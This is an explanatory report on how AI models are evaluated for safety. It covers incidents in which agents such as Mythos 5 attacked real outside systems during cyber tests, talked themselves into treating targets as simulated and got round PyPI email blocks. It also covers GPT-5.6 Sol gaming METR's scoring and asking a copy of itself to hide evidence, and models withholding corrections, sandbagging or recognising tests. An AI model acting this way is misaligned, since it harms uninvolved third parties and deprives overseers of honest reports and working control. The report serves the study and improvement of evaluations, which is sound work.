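AISI investigated by restarting the task from a standard summary of what the agent had done so far. It then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that going ahead would be harmful and went ahead anyway, or it wrongly decided that the target was simulated. It never wrongly concluded that a target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, since the errors all favoured carrying on.

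Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The replays started when an attack was already a likely next step, so the 83% figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people. The other models' lower rates are more useful, because they suggest that the set-up did not force the behaviour.

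These experiments also affect how to read the Astra result. AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its supply-chain test, because a model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a fake target is much less dangerous than one that attacks real ones. But the pattern in Mythos 5's errors suggests that a model may write "this is probably simulated" to justify continuing. Astra is another company's model, so this finding may not carry over, but it is still a good reason not to dismiss the 29.2% just because of what Astra wrote about its surroundings.

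### Safer tests

AISI traced its incident to several causes besides the model's persistence. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but the agents had no instructions on how they could use the open internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

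The simplest precaution is therefore to write the missing rule and check that the task has a legitimate solution. The Astra figures suggest that an explicit rule helps a great deal. But the edited summaries didn't change Mythos 5's behaviour, which suggests that testers can't rely on such a rule and also need barriers that work when the agent ignores its instructions.

AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access in any evaluation. It is building finer controls into its ranges to limit agents to little more than the access they need, and adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. It has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, and plans to have METR independently review the incident.

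After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began isolating its most capable models more strictly and encrypting their checkpoints. A system monitors all use of Astra with tools, including in training and evaluations, and alerts people who can stop the work. New models of this kind also have to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff can use them widely. Testing before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside the company.

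Each of these precautions makes the test less realistic. A human attacker has the internet, so an agent without it may look less capable than it would be if a criminal used it. Language models can safely simulate the internet, but Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation. Organisers can restore some realism by adding approved copies of common tools to the environment. A realistic opportunity to misbehave matters most in tests of propensity, and for these there may be no good substitute yet for a convincing simulation.

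Anthropic responded more drastically by halting external cyber evaluations of its models, which it disclosed in late August 2026. The pause prevents accidents and is defensible while the company and its testers repair their environments. Until it ends, however, the public has only Anthropic's word on how well its newest models can hack and whether they do it unasked.

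## Testing whether a model corrects its own errors

An agent that deletes the wrong file or attacks the wrong company can still limit the damage if it notices, stops and tells someone. "Self-correction" can refer to three abilities, and a model may have only one of them. The first is fixing a mistake in its reasoning or its task, such as a slip halfway through a tax calculation. The second is stopping or undoing a harmful or unauthorised action, for example by restoring a file it had no permission to delete. The third is admitting an error when someone asks about it.

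Self-correction is different from self-improvement, which means a model helping to build better models. A model could be excellent at designing training experiments and never check its own arithmetic. Self-correction is also different from accepting correction from people. Anthropic replayed parts of a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 was attacking real systems. When a message restating the task's limits came just before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, which shows that it accepted correction. Without the message it never stopped, so it showed no self-correction.

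### Why recovery can raise or lower the risk

Suppose that at each step of a job, an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake that will cause the job to fail unless it is corrected. If the agent corrects none of these mistakes, it finishes a 32-step job, the length of AISI's simulated attack on an office network, about 19% of the time (0.95^32). If it corrects four out of five, the chance of failure falls to 1% per step and it finishes about 72% of the time. The same calculation applies whether the agent is checking a company's accounts or breaking into its network.

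Mythos 5 showed the harmful side of this in one of Anthropic's incidents. It needed an email account to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. The model recovered from repeated setbacks but never corrected its most serious mistake, acting against outsiders' systems. A good score for repairing errors is reassuring only if the model also stops when it should.

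### A category that hardly exists

Developers and outside testers rarely name self-correction as something to test. In 2025, OpenAI gave biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as examples of areas for independent evaluation. Liu and colleagues assess five frontier risks, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, but not self-correction. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, the main topics were flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

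OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a closely related test, "Avoiding Accidental Data-Destructive Actions", which measures whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destroying data by accident. OpenAI kept this test in the card for GPT-5.6. But it measures prevention, so a model could pass it and still be very bad at recovering from the accidents it does cause. The card for GPT-6 Astra says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn in training to recognise their mistakes, but none of the alignment tests in the card measures that skill directly.

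Most of the evidence on whether models repair mistakes in their reasoning therefore comes from academic work. Anthropic's investigation of its own accidents provides the most detailed evidence on whether they stop.

### How to run the test

1. Choose an error that the model knows how to fix, and confirm this in a separate conversation. Otherwise, a failure may only show ignorance.
2. Plant the error in the model's earlier work, or run the task until one arises. Planting gives every run the same error. Natural errors are more realistic but harder to compare.
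3. Let the model continue without a hint. Even "Are you sure?" turns the exercise into a test of accepting correction.
4. Record separately whether the model notices the error, repairs it and reports it.
5. Repeat the test with the same error attributed to someone else. Then run it with no error, to see how often the model "corrects" work that was already right.

Outside testers may need special access for the second step, because most commercial models don't let users write part of the model's own reply. They may also need the chain of thought to tell whether the model noticed the harm. Anthropic's alignment researchers point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and carries on.

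In an example with invented figures, an agent has to clear old drafts from a shared folder. It starts from a summary of the work so far, which lists the deleted files. These include three signed contracts, with no note that deleting them was a mistake. The agent has access to a backup. In 200 runs, the summary lists the agent as the one who deleted the files, and in another 200, it lists a colleague.

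| Outcome | Agent's own error | Colleague's error | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the contracts should not have gone | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) | 33% |
| Restores them | 90 (45%) | 150 (75%) | 40% |
| Reports the deletion in its final message | 50 (25%) | 170 (85%) | 71% |

The last column shows how much worse the agent does when the error is its own. For restoring the files, the gap is 1 − 45/75, or 40%.

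This agent's biggest weakness is reporting its own errors. When it notices an error, it restores the files 75% of the time if the error is its own and 83% of the time if it is a colleague's. But it reports only 42% of the errors it notices in its own work, compared with 94% of those it notices in a colleague's. More training in spotting mistakes would do little to fix this.

Suppose that, among the runs in which the agent itself made the error, it restored the deleted contracts and reported the deletion in 40. In another 50 it restored them without telling the user, who therefore never learns that the agent deletes things it shouldn't. In 20 it noticed the error and did nothing about it. Testers should read those 20 transcripts first. A single combined score would not distinguish them from the other runs.

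The tester can then question the agent in the 70 runs where it noticed its error but didn't report it. It might admit the deletion in 49 runs when asked whether anything went wrong, and in 14 more when asked directly about the contracts. Its denials in the remaining seven runs would be the strongest evidence of dishonesty, because it had already noticed the error.

### The self-correction blind spot

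*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) made this kind of comparison on 14 openly available models that don't reason at length before answering. In the simplest example, the model's own reply already contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model ends its turn without correcting it. When the user makes the same claim, the model corrects it. Other tests used planted errors in longer maths problems and real errors from AI-written solutions.

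Tsui defines the blind spot as follows:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the same error from the user)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently fix many of these errors but didn't do so unprompted. A tester can therefore easily spoil the test by giving a hint.

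Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary training examples are mostly polished answers with almost no corrections, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Further training on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced one small model's blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were slightly better at fixing their own errors than the user's. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current frontier models, most of which reason at length.

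A model with a small blind spot can still leave most of its errors uncorrected. On the hardest set of problems, one small reasoning model had a blind spot of 0.5% but reached the right answer 49% of the time in either condition. Testers should publish the accuracy in each condition as well as the ratio.

One weakness of the design is that the model gets a fresh turn to respond when the user makes the error. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the fresh turn from the effect of who made the error. In an agent test, organisers can avoid this problem by changing only the name in the summary, as in the contracts example.

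Planted errors may also exaggerate the problem. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known how to fix many of the others.

Later work has not settled what causes the blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that existing methods improve self-correction without formally explaining why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it. It also cites research in which refining answers made them worse, which is a good reason to include runs with no error.

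In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied methods that make a model review its work. They found that these methods can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer. The results help a developer decide whether to add a review step, but they don't show whether a model would correct itself unprompted.

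### Agents that stopped and agents that didn't

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins by its models. It had disclosed three in July, in which the models acted on the false premise that they were offline or authorised, and it found the fourth later.

| Model | What it noticed | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | That it had broken its own target, making the task impossible | It tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work |
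| Claude Opus 4.7 | That the company was real, though it assumed the company was part of the exercise | Only when the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs of the real internet, which it mostly explained away | No; the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Eventually, that it had reached a real company | Yes |

The internal model in the last row was probably lucky to stop when it did. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. A tester who saw only the original run might have credited it with good judgement. Anthropic describes the model ending its attack in that run, but doesn't mention it removing the remote-control script it had planted.

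The Opus 4.6 case shows that an agent needs a working way to stop. The model recognised its mistake and tried to give up, but when it couldn't, it broke into a stranger's machine. In another experiment, Anthropic told the internal model that it could end an impossible task without penalty. When the replay began just after the model's target had gone down, the model quit within four turns every time. Testers should provide an exit like this and check that it works, or they may blame the model for a fault in the test.

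Testers should score whether a model notices a problem separately from whether it stops, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. It abandoned that route completely only when told unambiguously that the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

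The evidence also has to address the mistaken assumption. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence that it was real made almost no difference. But a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate at which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%.

Anthropic also found something that resembles Tsui's blind spot. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, called 79% of it real. Part of this gap must arise because Anthropic asked the copies to judge the evidence, while the original was working on its task. The comparison is fairer for the internal model, which was already considering whether the internet was real. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy. This suggests that reasoning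 models can misjudge their situation during a long task, even if they are good at catching errors in arithmetic.

All these results come from the company that built the models, and AI graders classified most of the answers. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Whether a model admits what it did

In 2024, Apollo Research questioned OpenAI's o1 about its actions after test runs in which it had schemed, and the model usually kept up the deception. When Apollo asked GPT-6 Astra follow-up questions in 2026, the model repeated false claims or withheld corrections to data it had falsified in some of its answers. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the rate. Astra rarely falsified data, so there may have been few cases to ask about, and the two results aren't enough to tell whether models have become more honest under questioning.

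The wording of a question can change whether a model admits an error. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, it admitted every time that it had no permission. The second question strongly hints at the answer, so the admission is weak evidence of honesty. Testers should start with an open question and report how much pressure they needed to get an admission.

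Mythos 5's answers also varied with who was supposed to read them. It acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when Anthropic described the reply as a private note. When Anthropic followed up such an admission by asking why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced what it was doing only 7% of the time.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, almost always acknowledged that the reasoning in the transcripts was biased, while Mythos 5 did so only about 23% of the time for its own incident. But the newer models were asked about another model's actions, and they might acknowledge bias less often in their own.

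An honest answer doesn't always lead to better behaviour either. Anthropic asked the internal model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but it carried on with its task in 210 of those 225, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Testers should therefore let the agent continue after it answers and record what it does next.

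## Reporting findings so that others can reproduce them

Whether others can use a finding depends largely on how much the tester writes down. Suppose a tester reports only that an image generator "made a fake photo of election fraud". The developer may be unable to reproduce the image to check whether a fix has worked, and an outside reader can't tell whether the failure happens every time or happened once.

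### From a note to a repeatable test

OpenAI usually asks testers for the prompt and output (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale and the reasons for choosing that level, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A second team also needs the model version, the settings and the number of attempts. A fuller version of the tester's note, with invented details, might look like this:

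| What to record | Example | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Two refused requests for "a fake photo", then a successful one for "a security-camera still of officials tipping ballots into a skip" | The earlier messages may have affected the result |
| Model and access route | Checkpoint of 12 March, through the chat app | Another version or route may have different safeguards |
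| Settings | Default picture size, standard instructions | Small changes can alter the output |
| Attempts | 4 successes in 10 tries with the same wording | One failed repeat would otherwise look like a repair |
| Severity and reason | High: the picture looks real and names a real town | Another grader can see why, and disagree |

Red teamers tested DALL-E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) warns that the two could give different results because their safeguards sometimes differed.

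The whole conversation is sometimes not enough to reproduce an attack. According to OpenAI, when AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a program that inserted a jailbreak and kept it in place from one turn to the next. Anyone repeating that attack would need the program as well as the prompts.

The developer then decides which of its policies, if any, the output breaks. The ballot picture might break a rule on election misinformation, but a satirist could reasonably ask for something similar. If no rule applies, the developer has to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable. The record should therefore keep the tester's rating next to the developer's decision, so that findings the developer disagrees with are not lost.

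The last step is to turn the finding into a test with many prompts and a grader, which is a person or program that marks the results. OpenAI did this for some of the gaps testers found in DALL-E 3's safeguards, using GPT-4 to expand the testers' prompts into a larger set. The grader, also built on GPT-4, checked whether ChatGPT had refused each request or removed the problematic content when rewriting the request for the image generator.

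This grader checked only the rewritten text, not the pictures. But harmless text can produce a forbidden picture, as when someone asks for "red liquid" to get blood. Prompts marked unsafe can also produce safe pictures, as OpenAI found when it trained a filter for sexual images and first labelled the pictures according to their prompts. OpenAI's test for pictures of public figures was better designed. OpenAI counted refusals and rewrites, then checked the pictures from the requests that ChatGPT hadn't refused.

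In this test, GPT-4 also wrote prompts, powered the ChatGPT that rewrote them, and marked the rewrites. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably. Nobody has shown that this happened with DALL-E 3, but having people mark a random sample would be an easy way to check.

A developer can also spoil a test by using its prompts to repair the model, because the score then rises even if the model has learned only those prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 publication from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a similar precaution for evaluators who adjust their own prompts and settings, which is to use 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and keep the rest for the final result.

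A general test can hide a known weakness, so it helps to keep a small set of prompts or pictures for each one. OpenAI's filter for sexual images caught about 88% of bad pictures on one general test both before and after a series of improvements. But on 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offensive area, the share it caught rose from 1.6% to 78.1%.

### What gets in the way of a repeat

Language models choose their words partly at random. Testers can reduce this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but the answers still vary, partly because of how the company's computers group requests together. Reproducing a finding therefore means getting a similar failure rate over many attempts rather than the same answer once.

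The model may also have changed. In one assessment, SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints and stated that it ran its knowledge tests on the more recent one at a very high reasoning setting. Reporting these details is good practice, but another team can repeat the tests only if the developer still makes that checkpoint available. Even models with the same name can differ, because some hosting companies compress them to save money. Testers can catch this by running a few questions first and comparing the scores with published ones.

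Differences in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, can be just as important. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. The token budget also matters. According to OpenAI, performance in AISI's own tests rose by up to 59% when models had 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model on the same task and publish very different results.

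Developers have good reasons to keep prompts secret. A published jailbreak helps attackers, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data and inflate its score. But without any examples, readers can't judge how hard the test was. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red teaming exercises and found that only three had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. Only one, Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers, had released all its attacks.

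Evaluators may modify a public test but keep its name. For o3, OpenAI changed the biology test ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but anyone who reran the original would get a score that isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

People also disagree about how severe a finding is. Feffer and colleagues separate harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, from those they say everyone agrees on, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind.

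A high rate of agreement between graders can be misleading. If two graders each mark 90% of outputs as harmless, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 85% would be barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved. In this example it is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include a statistic of this kind.

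### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had the right to review before publication. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score its work.

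METR calculated the result under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though both are for the same model and the same attempts. For comparison, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

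None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants to know how long a task the model can do without cheating, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without one. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate gives very little information.

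METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so another team could use METR's usual rule and still get a different result if it worded the instructions differently.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was right to publish all three figures, because readers who saw only the 11.3 hours could not have known how much that result depended on one scoring rule.

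### How much a few runs can show

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A product that handles a million such requests could still fail almost 10,000 times.

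This calculation assumes that the 300 requests are a random sample of the requests the claim is about. Hand-made attacks aren't a random sample, because testers choose attacks they expect to work. That may make 300 failed attacks stronger evidence of safety than 300 ordinary requests without a problem. But testers also tend to rework the same few ideas. If the 300 attacks are variations on three ideas, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, there are only three independent trials, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 63%.

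Even the 63% is valid only if the three ideas are a random sample of everything an attacker might try, which they are not. A more accurate report would state that these 300 attacks failed, how they differed, and how long the testers spent on them.

Small numbers also make models hard to compare. On AISI's simulated office network, one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one finished 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test shows how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance if both checkpoints were equally good. There were 9 successes in 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 runs succeed. In 62,120 of them, the split between the two groups of ten is 3 to 6 or more uneven, in either direction:

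p = 62,120 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint may still be better, but there are too few runs to show it. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on such problems in February 2026. According to Future Ethics, the guidance advises evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and sometimes report results from more than one model. It also distinguishes accuracy on the test itself from accuracy on questions outside the test, which even a very precise score on 50 test questions may still predict poorly.

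### When the model recognises the test

Even a large, random and carefully scored test can make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how this could affect two kinds of test. In an ability test, a model might deliberately do badly (known as sandbagging) because it expects a high score to lead to retraining or withdrawal. In a test of behaviour, it might act more honestly or cooperatively than it otherwise would.

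Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 test runs, testers would see about two failures, a rate of 0.2%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a setup indicating that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two of the tests and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. The scores are more reassuring about this situation than about others, because a model that suspects a test for sandbagging also has a reason to answer correctly.

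In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, gives evidence that a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. When researchers changed what a model had written about being tested, the model's rate of covert action also changed. The effect was clear but partial, and he says nobody fully knows why.

Testers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller experiment with another model, the gap was 65.3 points.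 These results show that when a model doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. They don't show how common this behaviour is in commercial models, because the researchers created it themselves.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the openly available models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested. Training may also teach models to leave such thoughts out of their reasoning. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised the written reasoning of Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7 during training, which may have taught them to write what a monitor would like to see.

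OpenAI caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. In one of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because a company that detects these problems would probably detect worse ones. If future models show far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection.

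A developer might fairly object that no result could then satisfy METR, since even good behaviour would be suspicious. METR answers that testers need other evidence to tell a well-behaved model from one that is only being careful during the test. Getting that evidence requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

Researchers have partial remedies for models' awareness of being tested. More plausible tasks help, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that removing instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness in its tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) altered a model's internal calculations as it ran, which made it behave in tests as it did in ordinary use. But they had trained the model to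 behave differently in tests, so they knew what they were trying to remove. Outside testers rarely have the access to a model's internals that this method needs.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Three recent sets of guidance cover much of what a second team needs to reproduce a finding. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 and the international network's document of July 2026 are less specific about subject matter.

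| Guidance | What a report should include | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Threat, example question, model version, grader agreement, uncertainty, human comparison, what would change the conclusion | Designed for benchmarks, so not sufficient for red teaming or uplift trials |
| Playbook by OpenAI | The claim, harness, budget and safeguards; checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and sandbagging | Doesn't settle how to test what a model does unasked |
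| Best practice by the International Network | Full logs, exact settings, repeated trials, uncertainty, spoken signs of evaluation awareness | Excludes red teaming, agents, expert assessment and uplift trials |

STREAM has the strictest reporting requirements. Readers can give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and information that appears only in another document doesn't count. For full credit, developers must say which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

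But STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. Existing reports could also be better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from that spring, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the other two left out.

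The playbook's most useful advice is that testers should state the claim they are testing. A fixed harness is fair for comparing two models, but may underestimate what either can do. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants testers to describe the result as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. An attack that works once in 20 attempts may still be practical, because at $5 per attempt each success costs about $100 on average.

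No document in the table fully covers how to report a red teaming campaign, but organisers can combine them, using STREAM for the threat and the grading, the playbook for the attack budget, and the network's advice for logs and versions. Small teams may not have the resources to do all of this, and the network says that what they should do first is still an open question.

### When publication would be dangerous

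Publishing some details would help attackers more than readers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three levels. The public gets the main findings, a description of the analysis and the study's limitations. Trusted networks also get the full threat models and detailed methods. Specific model weaknesses and private datasets stay confidential.

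The Forum adds that the level for some items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. This is understandable, since it is safer to publish that a model can't do something than to publish how it can. But if developers publish reassuring results and restrict alarming ones, the public record will make models look safer than the full results do. Developers can reduce this bias by announcing every test beforehand and later publishing either the results or a statement that they are restricted.

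When some details of a test have to stay secret, a second team can repeat the test in private. The developer gives the team the prompts, the grading rules and the same checkpoint, and the team reruns the test with its own staff. McCaslin and colleagues propose a lighter version, in which an independent body such as a government institute sees the omitted details and confirms in the developer's report that it has seen them. They count this version as meeting their standard.

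Such a confirmation may mean only that someone read the details. To make it useful, the second team should state whether it reran the test, how many runs it made, how closely the results matched, and what it disagreed with. It should also write some new prompts and use its own graders on a sample, or it could repeat the developer's mistakes. Readers still have to trust the second team, since they can't check its work either. SecureBio gives them a little more information by publishing its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, and by correcting errors publicly.

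### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University see weak reporting as part of a larger problem. They argue that treating red teaming as the answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them much. Testers found problems in all six exercises the researchers reviewed, but none led a developer to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell from public information whether the developer had fixed the problems. Some testers with limited time focused on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

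Their criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they found that in every case they studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their cases are also old, involving models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the numbers of runs and attacks for several outside tests, which is a clear improvement.

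Defenders of red teaming reply that discovery and measurement are different aims. In its DALL-E 3 system card, OpenAI describes red teaming as an exploration, not a comprehensive assessment of every risk. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team says its work goes beyond benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole products. Testers who explore this way need to follow hunches, which would make a measurement unreliable. But discovery can require much less evidence than measurement. For example, one recording, rather than 300 random trials, was enough to establish that GPT-4o could imitate its user's voice.

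The reply works for findings, since one recording is enough to prove that a failure is possible. It doesn't work for clean results, because an unsuccessful search proves little unless readers know how thorough it was. In its playbook, OpenAI told outside evaluators to report the budget or effort allowed in tests of safeguards, but its card for Astra, published three months later, left out how many hours the four private firms had spent testing to reach their clean result.

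Feffer and colleagues propose questions that organisers should answer before, during and after a campaign. They also want reports to name any significant risks that testers knowingly left out, and to give the full cost, which was missing from all six cases they studied. Costs are fairly safe to publish, and without them other organisations can't easily plan a similar test. Others share the view that red teaming isn't enough on its own. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it a small part of a more complete set of tools. Ahmad and colleagues, who thank Feffer for his comments, say it needs thresholds set by outsiders and someone accountable for the risks it finds. A developer could start by publishing its serious findings, who was responsible for fixing each one, and whether the released version passed the repeat test.

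## Judging whether the testers are independent

A tester can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. METR, for example, takes no fees from AI companies, but it can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. Asking six separate questions is therefore more useful than asking whether a tester is independent.

| Question | Usual answer for a pre-release test |
|---|---|
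| Who chose the tester? | The developer |
| Who set the scope? | The developer sets the access and the dates; the tester often chooses the methods |
| Who paid? | The developer, a charitable funder or a government |
| Who could block publication? | The developer, through confidentiality terms |
| What other ties exist? | Free use of models, joint research, other business, friendships |
| Who decides what follows? | The developer |

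A bad answer to one of these questions suggests what kind of error to look for, though it doesn't make the result false. The testers may never have tested the most awkward subject if the developer set the scope, or may have withheld their findings about it if the developer could block publication.

### Who picks the testers and the scope

Developers nearly always pick the testing organisation, and sometimes they also approve the individual testers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is sensible because the team will handle unreleased models. But a company could use the same power to keep out its sharpest critics, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. A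 testing organisation could help by publishing how many people the company rejected and on which grounds.

The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors and how deep the work goes. Testers have the most freedom when they apply their own methods and the least when they only add staff or expertise to the developer's own testing. The Forum acknowledges that such support is less about evaluating safety claims. A system card may list both kinds of work under "external testing".

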